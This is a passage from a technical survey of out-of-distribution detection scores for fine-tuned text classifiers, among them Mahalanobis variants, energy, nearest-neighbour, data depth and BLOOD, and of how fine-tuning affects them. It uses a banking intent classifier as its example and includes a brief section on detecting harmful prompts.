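The density formula at the start of this section implies that $d_c(h) - d_0(h)$ equals $-2\log\left(p_c(h)/p_0(h)\right)$ plus a constant. The score is thus a likelihood ratio that compares how well a text fits the best class with how well it fits the ID data as a whole. In a direction where all the classes are distributed alike, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian match, so their contributions cancel. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, this removed the noise from the 1,023 uninformative directions and raised the AUROC to 100%.

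The cancellation can also remove useful evidence. In the two-class example, the background Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and covariance diag(13, 0.25). The point $y$ has a squared distance of 16 to the nearest class and 16.69 to the background, so its relative distance is −0.69. The mean of the first class has a squared distance of 0 to its own class and 9/13 ≈ 0.69 to the background, so its relative distance is also −0.69.

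| Text | Mahalanobis score | Distance to background | Relative distance | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class mean, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| $y$ = (0, 2) | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 | 98.9% |
| $x$ = (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 50% |
| (12, 0) | 9 | 6.23 | 2.77 | over 99.99% |

The relative distance gives $y$ the same score as a perfectly typical transfer request, and it would give that score to a text at (0, 200) too. But it ranks $x$, the balance question halfway between two actions, as much more foreign than $y$. The plain Mahalanobis score ranks them in the opposite order, which is wrong if $x$ is the foreign text.

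This blind spot is general. The background covariance is the shared covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N} (\mu_c - \mu_0)(\mu_c - \mu_0)^\top$$

The added matrix has rank at most $K - 1$, and from this one can show that the relative distance depends on $h$ only through the numbers $(\mu_c - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, which also determine the softmax probabilities of the Gaussian classifier. With three actions and 768 dimensions, the relative distance therefore does not change along at least 766 directions, and neither do the softmax probabilities. Unlike softmax, the relative distance can flag a text, such as the one at (12, 0), that lies too far out along the remaining directions.

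The relative distance should thus help most when the ignored directions contain mainly noise. Ren and colleagues' results on CLINC150 with BERT fit this expectation. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 75.5% with the plain score and 92.0% with the relative one. After fine-tuning, it was 97.9% with the plain score, 97.6% with the relative score and 97.0% with MSP. Ren and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappears because fine-tuning removes most of the disruptive features. Podolskiy and colleagues' finding also suggests that after fine-tuning the low-variance directions contain evidence against foreign queries, and that subtracting the background discards much of it.

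The relative distance can still help when the plain score performs poorly after fine-tuning. On Ren and colleagues' bacterial DNA task, a fine-tuned BERT-style model had an AUROC of 55.9% with the plain score and 72.0% with the relative one. This only matched MSP, the simplest baseline, which also had 72.0%. A developer can calculate both distances from the same embeddings with little extra computation and compare them on near-OOD texts.

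The number of classes also affects near-OOD detection. Talur and colleagues found that increasing the number of CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20 reduced the distance from an OOD query to the nearest class mean by 20%. More classes leave less empty space between them, so the assumption that OOD texts fall in low-density regions is less likely to hold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies the relative distance to models that generate text, with separate Gaussians for the input and output embeddings. These models have no classes, so the background Gaussian must be fitted to different data, or the difference between the two distances would always be zero. For images, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically. The method's AUROC averaged 79.8% across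 four near-OOD tests, compared with 68.8% for the plain Mahalanobis score. The adjustment also improved the relative distance.

### Outliers and embedding length

Mislabelled training texts can also distort the covariance. If the bank's staff have labelled some fraud reports as transfers, those reports lie far from the transfer mean and inflate the variance, which reduces the Mahalanobis distance of out-of-distribution texts. The minimum covariance determinant, a standard remedy for outliers, estimates the covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the data.

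Maciejewski and colleagues found that this remedy works badly in high dimensions. In their simulations, which contained no outliers, new ID points lay even farther from the fitted model than with the ordinary estimate, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions. The gap persisted even when there were more than five times as many points as dimensions, a common rule of thumb for the method. For a text classifier, it is probably safer to read the training texts farthest from their own class means, correct any wrong labels and refit the ordinary matrix.

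Müller and Hein's repair addresses the varying lengths of embeddings. In SwinV2, images with long embedding vectors got high OOD scores and those with short vectors got low ones, whether or not they were foreign. Single-colour images, which should be easy to reject, often produced short vectors and passed as familiar. Müller and Hein therefore divide every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

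$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Mahalanobis++ divides each embedding by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This brought the class covariances closer together, cutting the squared relative difference from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. For ViT-augreg, whose embeddings already fitted the Gaussian model well, the figure stayed at 0.05. Normalisation improved detection consistently across 44 image models. It removes a difference between classes that had been distorting the score, although the embeddings still aren't truly Gaussian, since points on a sphere can't be.

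Müller and Hein tested only images, and normalisation may help less with text. BERT-style encoders already rescale their vectors at every layer, and the class means in Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa model varied in length by only about 1%. Normalisation also discards any evidence contained in an embedding's length. It is worth trying if the scores of held-out ID texts rise with the lengths of their embeddings, with the means and covariance refitted on the normalised embeddings.

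## Other scores, and which layer to take the embedding from

Shrinkage, the relative distance and normalisation all still use the class means and the covariance matrix. Other scores use neither, and they fail on different texts. The scores' ranking depends on the data and on which layer the embedding comes from.

### Energy

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

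$$d_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The transfer request, with logits 5, 1 and 0, has an energy of −5.02, and the balance question, with 2, 1 and 0, has −2.41. The line of poetry, with −3, −7 and −8, has 2.98. Energy therefore separates the line of poetry from the transfer request, although MSP gives them the same score. Computing it requires only the classifier's output.

The score relies on out-of-distribution texts getting low logits overall. Training doesn't enforce this, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

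With two classes, energy should add little to MSP. The gradients for the two logits are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two weight vectors in the classification layer stays about as small as it was at initialization. The logits are then roughly $z$ and $-z$, and both scores depend only on the gap between them. Baran and colleagues found that energy and MSP were within 1.1 points of AUROC on all six pairs of two-class sentiment datasets they tested. With seven classes of news headlines, using energy instead of MSP raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 77.6% on held-out news classes and from 74.8% to 84.8% on tweets.

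*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct check. With RoBERTa trained on a set of patents, energy reached 85.8% and MSP 70.2%. With only two of the patent classes, MSP was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 88.2%. But on a two-class version of a film-genre dataset, energy still beat MSP by 7 points with RoBERTa, and lost by 3 points with another encoder, ELECTRA.

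### Distances to individual texts

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text's embedding to the $k$-th closest ID embedding, $h_{(k)}$:

$$d_{\text{kNN}}(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The $k$-nearest-neighbor score needs no labels and no assumption about the shape of a class. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training text.

The cosine score is one minus the highest cosine similarity to any ID text. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1 - \cos)$, so on normalised embeddings this score ranks texts exactly as the nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 1$ does.

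Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores can disagree when a class has two clusters. Suppose the transfer intent contains payments to friends, with embeddings at (−6, 0), (−4, 0), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), and transfers between a customer's own accounts, with embeddings at (4, 0), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). The class mean is (0, 0), where no training text lies, and the covariance is diag(25.5, 0.5).

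| New text | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest text |
|---|---|---|
| Balance question at (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Valid transfer at (5, 1.5) | 5.48 | 0.5 |

The Mahalanobis score ranks the balance question as the most familiar text possible, while the nearest-neighbour score correctly ranks it as the less familiar of the two texts. But like other ordinary distances, the nearest-neighbour score can miss a small departure in a direction where ID texts hardly vary.

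It also struggles when classes differ in density. Suppose fraud reports lie about 0.1 apart and transfer requests about 2 apart. A text 1 unit from the nearest fraud reports then looks more familiar than an ordinary transfer request. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a text's local density with that of its neighbours. Write $N_k(a)$ for the $k$ nearest ID texts to $a$, and $r_k(b)$ for the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The density and the score are

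$$\rho(a) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \max\left(r_k(b), \lVert a - b\rVert\right)\right]^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \frac{\rho(b)}{\rho(a)}$$

The text near the fraud reports scores about 10, and an ordinary transfer request scores about 1. Duplicate training texts can make a density infinite, so a developer should remove them first.

All three scores require the bank to store its ID embeddings. The embeddings of CLINC150's 15,000 training queries, with 768 dimensions each, take up 46 megabytes. An exact search takes about 11.5 million multiplications per request, compared with 0.7 million for an efficient Mahalanobis score. Running the encoder takes much more computation than either.

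### Changing the network so that confidence falls with distance

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) makes two changes to the classifier, one of which is spectral normalisation. This limits how far a layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many networks have layers of the form $h + g(h)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, each layer preserves at least a share $1 - c$ of the distance between two texts, so the network can't give an out-of-distribution text the same representation as a familiar one. Self-attention has no built-in limit on how far it stretches distances, so this guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to BERT.

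The second change replaces the classification layer with an approximate Gaussian process. For each text, this produces average logits $m(h)$ and a variance $v(h)$ that grows with distance from the training texts. A common approximation to the class probabilities is

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{m(h)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(h)/8}}\right)$$

In SNGP, higher variance far from the training data shrinks the gaps between the logits and moves the probabilities towards $1/K$, so MSP falls with distance. The developer has to retrain the classifier to use SNGP, which rules it out for a bank that wants to keep its finished model unchanged.

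### Where the ranking changes

Baran and colleagues compared eight scores on the same fine-tuned RoBERTa models, with five training runs per dataset. Besides MSP, energy and nearest neighbours, they included GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradient at the classification layer, and ViM, which combines the logits with the embedding. ViM's ranking is equivalent to

$$d_{\text{ViM}}(h) = \alpha \lVert r(h) \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

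where $r(h)$ is the part of the embedding outside the main directions of ID variation and $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The table gives AUROCs for six of their tests.

| Training data | Foreign data | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Held-out news classes | 74.2% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| News headlines | Tweets | 74.8% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
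| News headlines | IMDB | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Computer newsgroups | Politics newsgroups | 91.5% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 75.7% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 76.0% | 74.9% | 66.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% |

ViM was best on all six pairs of newsgroup topics. But when the classifier was trained on ten-word headlines, ViM did worse than MSP on the long IMDB and Yelp reviews, and Baran and colleagues suspect that it is sensitive to this change in length. The nearest-neighbour score beat MSP on every pair. GradNorm improved detection of semantic shift but worsened detection of background shift.

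The other three scores offered little benefit. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, stayed within a point of the energy score. DICE, which drops some of the classification layer's weights, scored below MSP on every pair, as did KL-matching, which compares a text's class probabilities with typical ones.

Baran and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, so tuning might change how the scores rank. They also left out the Mahalanobis score, so their results don't show whether nearest neighbours are better than Mahalanobis. Comparing figures across papers wouldn't settle this either, because differences in data preparation and training can apparently matter more than the choice of score. For RoBERTa trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, Baran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.7% for MSP, while Jelenić and colleagues measured 54.3%.

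### Why the last layer may not be the best source

Fine-tuning trains the last layer to separate the known classes. It doesn't encourage a bank's classifier to preserve a difference between two messages if that difference never affects the label, even though it might reveal a request outside those classes. Lower layers change less. When Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA on Amazon reviews, representations changed much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones. But lower layers represent more about word forms and grammar and less about meaning, so they aren't an obvious replacement for the last layer.

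The start marker raises a similar problem. RoBERTa's pretraining includes no task that uses this marker as a summary of the text, so without fine-tuning its vector may be a poor one. A common alternative averages over all $T$ tokens, all $L$ layers or both:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{LT} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}$$

Averaging over tokens uses the whole text directly, but it dilutes local evidence. One foreign phrase in a 200-word message barely moves the average.

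A developer can also compute a separate score $d_\ell$ at each layer and combine the scores with weights. Learning the weights usually requires OOD examples. A simple unsupervised option is to subtract each score's mean on held-out ID texts, divide by its standard deviation, and add up the results. This stops a layer from dominating the sum just because its scores are large, but it weights a useless layer as heavily as a good one.

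### L-Mahalanobis

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, report that adding up Mahalanobis scores from every layer of an intent classifier works much worse than using the last layer. Their L-Mahalanobis score first passes the features of the earlier layers through tanh, which squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1:

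$$d_{\text{L-Maha}}(x) = d_n(h_n) + \sum_{\ell < n} d_\ell(\tanh h_\ell)$$

Each $d_\ell$ has its own class means and covariance. Shen and colleagues chose tanh by experiment to bring the layers into a common space. Tanh may also help by limiting the effect of a few very large coordinates.

On CLINC150, averaged over ten runs, L-Mahalanobis raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 96.9% to 97.9% and cut the FPR95 from 11.8% to 9.5%. With BERT, the AUROC rose from 96.9% to 97.5%. These gains are modest. Podolskiy and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 98.4% on the same dataset with RoBERTa and the plain Mahalanobis score. When Shen and colleagues modified the classification layer to divide the logits by a learned number, RoBERTa's plain score reached 98.1%, and using the other layers added only 0.1 points.

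### Data depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, average a text's embeddings over all layers and measure how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. Their measure, the integrated rank-weighted depth, works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ and project the new text and the $n$ training texts of its predicted class onto it.
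2. Find the share of training texts on each side of the new text, and keep the smaller share.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

With $m$ directions and $F_u$ for the share of training texts at or below a given point along $u$, the depth is

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\left\{F_{u_j}(u_j^\top h),\; 1 - F_{u_j}(u_j^\top h)\right\}$$

If, along one direction, 300 of 1,000 training texts lie on one side of a request and 700 on the other, that direction contributes 0.3. It contributes 0 if the request lies beyond all of them. A lower depth means the request is less like the training texts, so the OOD score is $-D(h)$. The calculation doesn't require a covariance matrix or assume that classes are Gaussian.

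Depth can still fail on a class with two clusters. In the transfer example, the balance question at (0, 0) has half the training texts on each side in almost any direction, so its depth is 0.5, the highest possible. Depth also makes little use of directions with low variance. In 768 dimensions, projecting onto a random direction typically keeps only about 4% of a departure along any one axis, which ordinary variation along the other axes can hide.

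Colombo and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, and tested each model against other datasets. Their averages cover 1,440 configurations, including different random seeds and stages of fine-tuning. The layer with the best AUROC depended on the score used.

| Source of the embedding | Mahalanobis | Data depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
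| Logits | 71.7% | 82.4% |
| All layers, joined into one long vector | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% |

The Mahalanobis score was slightly better than the depth score on the last layer, but using more layers made it worse while improving the depth score. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the combined embeddings are too far from Gaussian. When the layers are concatenated, a poor covariance estimate could also contribute, since twelve layers of 768 numbers give 9,216 dimensions. But the Mahalanobis score also got worse when the layers were averaged, and the added dimensions can't explain that because averaging leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

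Most of the advantage of depth on averaged layers over last-layer Mahalanobis came from sentiment data. Depth had an AUROC of 93.8% against 86.3% on SST-2, and 98.6% against 93.3% on IMDB. On TREC-10, Mahalanobis did better, with an AUROC of 99.0% against 97.6% and a false alarm rate at 95% detection of 4.4% against 12.2%. Mahalanobis also did better than depth when RoBERTa had trained for more than 10,000 steps. The requests a bank receives are more like TREC-10's short questions than like film reviews, so the case for depth is weaker for a bank.

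### BLOOD

A bank that buys a classifier may get the weights without the training data. It can then compute MSP or energy, but not distances to ID texts. Jelenić and colleagues designed BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution Detection) for this situation. They expected training to make the step from one layer to the next smoother for ID texts than for OOD texts, meaning that a small change in a layer's input changes its output less.

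Let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $\ell + 1$ with respect to layer $\ell$. The score is the sum of its squared entries:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} (J_\ell)_{ij}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top J_\ell v)^2\right]$$

Computing the whole matrix $J_\ell$ would be slow, so Jelenić and colleagues estimated the sum of its squared entries using 50 pairs of random vectors $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They averaged $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$ over the pairs, which works because the cross terms cancel in expectation. For a 12-layer encoder, 50 passes through one layer take at least as much computation as four passes through the whole model.

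Tests of BLOOD used RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight classification datasets, with sentences from a large general corpus as OOD data. BLOOD, computed between the last two layers, beat all six rival methods that need no training data in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Mahalanobis distance, which needs training data, beat BLOOD in 15. With ELECTRA on patents, for example, BLOOD reached 96.7%, energy 84.6% and Mahalanobis 98.3%.

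BLOOD did much worse on simple tasks. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced the patent data to two classes, its AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 96.7% to 71.7%, while MSP rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. They think training makes the steps for foreign texts less smooth when the task is hard, but not when it is easy. BLOOD was also weak on semantic shift, scoring 61.6% with RoBERTa on held-out newsgroups, compared with 69.5% for MSP and 72.0% for Mahalanobis. On background shift from SST-2 to Yelp, it beat Mahalanobis by 62.7% to 59.4%, but neither is good enough for a working detector. A bank that wants to detect unsupported banking requests would probably do better with MSP or energy.

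### Detecting harmful prompts with several embedding models

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use OOD detection to identify harmful prompts to a language model, treating safe prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD. Their method, T3, embeds each prompt with three ready-made models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and computes four nearest-neighbour features per model. A density model or a one-class support vector machine, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the twelve features into a score.

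With about 40,000 safe prompts as ID data, the support vector version had an AUROC of 99.4% on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, and a false alarm rate of 2.0% at 95% detection. On the same data, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 80.3%, Mahalanobis 72.6% and energy 57.7%. The support vector version was much weaker on XSTest, where its AUROC was 58.0%. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it reached 95.8%, while plain nearest neighbours had 42.5% and Mahalanobis 27.2%. The last two scores are below 50%, which means these methods tended to rank harmful requests as more typical than safe ones. A fluent request for something dangerous can look ordinary, so a score for unfamiliarity can miss it.

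The strong results also depend on seeing many test prompts together. Two of the four features use the distance from a prompt to its neighbours in the test batch. If the batch contains many similar harmful prompts, they lie close together, and few safe prompts fall within that distance. Without these two features, the false alarm rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. A service that receives one prompt at a time, with harmful ones rare and varied, may see rates closer to 20–35%. Larger embedding models didn't help. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on OffensEval fell to 90.1% and the false alarm rate rose to 39.8%.

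### What each score requires

The table lists what a developer needs beyond a finished classifier, with costs on top of the classifier's own run.

| Score | Labels | ID texts | Hidden layers | Extra cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | No | No | No | Negligible |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | For fitting | One | Small |
| Nearest neighbour, cosine | No | Stored embeddings | One | Grows with the number of stored texts |
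| Local outlier factor | No | Stored embeddings and densities | One | Same search as nearest neighbour |
| ViM | No | For fitting | One, plus logits | Small |
| SNGP | Yes | For retraining | Changes the network | Small after retraining |
| Data depth on averaged layers | Predicted labels are enough | Stored projections | All | One projection per random direction |
| L-Mahalanobis | Yes | For fitting | All | One Mahalanobis score per layer |
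| BLOOD, last step | No | No | Last step, with weights | At least four encoder runs |
| T3 | No | Stored embeddings | No, uses separate models | Three embedding models and a batch of test texts |

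## Whether to fine-tune the encoder, and for how long

Most of the scores above are computed from the encoder's embeddings, which fine-tuning changes. Published results seem to conflict over whether this helps detection. Podolskiy and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the supported intents "plays a crucial role" in detecting unsupported ones. Uppaal and colleagues found that a pretrained RoBERTa was a nearly perfect detector without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning made it worse.

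Both groups tested RoBERTa on the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, but with different ID data. Podolskiy and colleagues used CLINC150's 150 intents, so the ID and OOD texts were all short requests to an assistant. Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, so their detector only had to tell a short request from a newsgroup post. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, ran the CLINC150-only test with and without fine-tuning. With the Mahalanobis score, fine-tuning cut the FPR95 from 73.3% to 12.3%. In the newsgroup test, fine-tuning raised the FPR95 from 0% to 18.9%.

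### Nine dataset pairs, with and without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues compared the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning to three ways of fine-tuning it, each for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The first used cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The second, task-adaptive pretraining, continued RoBERTa's masked-word prediction on the ID texts for three epochs before switching to cross-entropy. The third added a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together. The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score.

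| ID data | Foreign data | Untouched | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K captions | 0.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
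| 20 Newsgroups | News Category | 0.0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 out-of-scope | 0.0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| News Category | Held-out news classes | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the encoder did better in all eight tests where the out-of-distribution text came from another dataset, but much worse when it came from held-out news classes. On those classes, contrastive fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 55.0% to 87.7%. The nearest-neighbour score had a higher AUROC with both encoders, and fine-tuning raised it from 81.6% to 92.5%. Most of these figures come from single training runs, although repeating two of the newsgroup tests three times gave similar results.

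Surface cues such as length make many of these pairs easy to tell apart. But length can't explain everything, since IMDB reviews are nearly as long as newsgroup posts and the encoder without fine-tuning still accepted only 1.2% of the reviews as in-distribution.

### From one domain cluster to many class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the embeddings are arranged. They measured dispersion, the average angle between pairs of class means, and compactness, the average angle between a text and its own class mean. Before fine-tuning, 20 Newsgroups had a dispersion of 1.5° and a compactness of 4.3°. A typical post was therefore farther from its own class mean than the class means were from each other, and the classes overlapped almost completely. The whole dataset formed one narrow cluster, with texts from other domains outside it.

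One epoch of cross-entropy training split the single cluster into separate class clusters, raising the dispersion to 91.0° and the compactness to 19.6°. After ten epochs, the dispersion was 92.2°, close to the 93.0° of 20 class means spaced as far apart as possible. A text from another domain now tends to land between the class clusters it most resembles, where it is harder to tell from an unusual in-distribution text.

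Before fine-tuning, the encoder places an unseen class from the same domain inside the domain cluster. The bank's balance question is among the transfer requests because all of them are short messages about accounts. Fine-tuning teaches the encoder to separate banking topics, and some of what it learns also applies to topics it wasn't trained on. Before fine-tuning on News Category, headlines from held-out classes were only 0.1° farther from the nearest class mean than ID headlines. After one epoch, the difference was 12.2°.

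These angles can't fully explain the Mahalanobis results. That score stays the same if training only stretches or squeezes the embedding space along some direction, because the covariance changes too. Suppose newsgroup posts have a standard deviation of 1 along a direction in which RTE texts lie 10 units away. That direction adds 10² = 100 to the RTE texts' squared distance. If fine-tuning shrinks both the standard deviation and the gap tenfold, the direction still adds (1/0.1)² = 100. But if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the gap shrinks to 0.2, the direction adds only (0.2/0.1)² = 4. Fine-tuning must therefore shrink the differences between domains more than the variation within a domain.

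### The features that fine-tuning distorts

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of loss directly. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly trained small classifiers to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped from the model's embeddings. Neither property determines whether a review is positive. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on sentiment rose, while accuracy on both properties fell, along with the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews. Length matters in this test because IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 snippets.

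A correlation over training doesn't prove that the lost features caused the decline, so Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve those features. They used four tests of background shift and four of semantic shift. The table gives the average FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score.

| Encoder | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
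| Optimiser that limits forgetting (RecAdam) | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Ten times the learning rate for the classification layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Classification layer first, then the whole network | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods helped with background shift, which supports the explanation. But none worked nearly as well as the encoder without fine-tuning, and the most effective one made semantic shift harder to detect. Training the classification layer first probably helps because a randomly initialised layer causes large, unhelpful updates to the encoder at the start of training.

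### Early stopping

If detection of text from other domains gets worse with training, a developer can stop training earlier. With task-adaptive pretraining on 20 Newsgroups, and RTE as the out-of-distribution data, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping. In their cross-entropy results, how much early stopping helps depends on the data and the score.

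| ID and foreign data | Epochs | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 1 | 79.1% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| | 10 | 85.8% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 1 | 93.8% | 95.1% | 89.4% | 69.9% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 78.1% |
| News Category, held-out classes | 1 | 74.5% | 82.9% | 92.7% | 73.9% |
| | 10 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 84.4% |

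On IMDB, the last nine epochs added almost nothing to accuracy and raised the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 25.4% to 61.8%, so stopping early was clearly better for detecting SST-2. Stopping after one epoch lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points on 20 Newsgroups and by more than 14 points on News Category, where it also made the Mahalanobis score worse. MSP improved with more training on all three pairs, so the advice to stop early applies only to distance scores used to detect text from other domains.

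Early stopping also can't prevent the loss in OOD detection that occurs during the first epoch. On 20 Newsgroups and RTE, the FPR95 rose from 0% to 22.1% in the first epoch of cross-entropy training and then only to 28.5% over the next nine. A developer who has no OOD texts for validation can save the model after every epoch and keep the earliest one whose ID accuracy is close to the best.

### Training only part of the model

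A more drastic option, called linear probing, is to freeze the encoder and train only the classification layer. This leaves the embeddings unchanged, but they don't separate the classes well. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues reached about 61% accuracy this way after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

Parameter-efficient tuning lies between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds small learned matrices to them. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into each layer. Prefix-tuning learns extra vectors that the model processes before the text. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on six decoder-only models, using the energy score. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest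 and largest models. Banking77 is a dataset of 77 banking intents, some of which Cho and colleagues held out.

| Training method | CLINC150, GPT-2 small | CLINC150, GPT-J | Banking77, GPT-2 small | Banking77, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification layer only | 83.0% | 91.9% | 73.0% | 89.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| LoRA, 0.1% of parameters | 95.0% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
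| Adapters, 0.1% of parameters | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |

Training a thousandth as many parameters gave most or all of the benefit of full fine-tuning on intents, and did slightly better on the held-out banking intents. Prefix-tuning was less reliable, scoring as low as 80.8% on Banking77 with GPT-Neo. Cho and colleagues tested only intents, so it is unclear whether these methods also preserve the features that reveal a change of domain. Developers can also switch off LoRA and adapters to recover the original encoder without storing a second copy.

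Better pooling can narrow the gap for a frozen encoder. When Chen and colleagues averaged RoBERTa's token vectors over its first and last layers, the frozen encoder's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. The evidence on whether larger models narrow the gap further is mixed. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa Large did worse than the base model on both kinds of shift, and Cho and colleagues found that frozen models up to the size of GPT-J still lagged far behind a fine-tuned BERT.

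Newer models may change this. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report strong detection on CLINC150 and SST with frozen Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used no class labels, and the one-mean Mahalanobis score caught up with a more elaborate detector as the models grew. However, their language baselines did not include an encoder fine-tuned on the intent labels, so a bank with such labels can't conclude that fine-tuning is unnecessary.

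### Combining the untouched and fine-tuned encoders

Since the two encoders fail on different texts, Chen and colleagues run both and average their Mahalanobis scores. They first put the two scores on a common scale, as in the earlier method for combining layers, using each score's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on held-out ID texts:

$$d_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

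Here $d_{\text{pre}}$ comes from the pretrained encoder and $d_{\text{ft}}$ from the fine-tuned one. The table gives FPR95 on Chen and colleagues' eight tests, averaged over five random seeds.

| ID data | Foreign data | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
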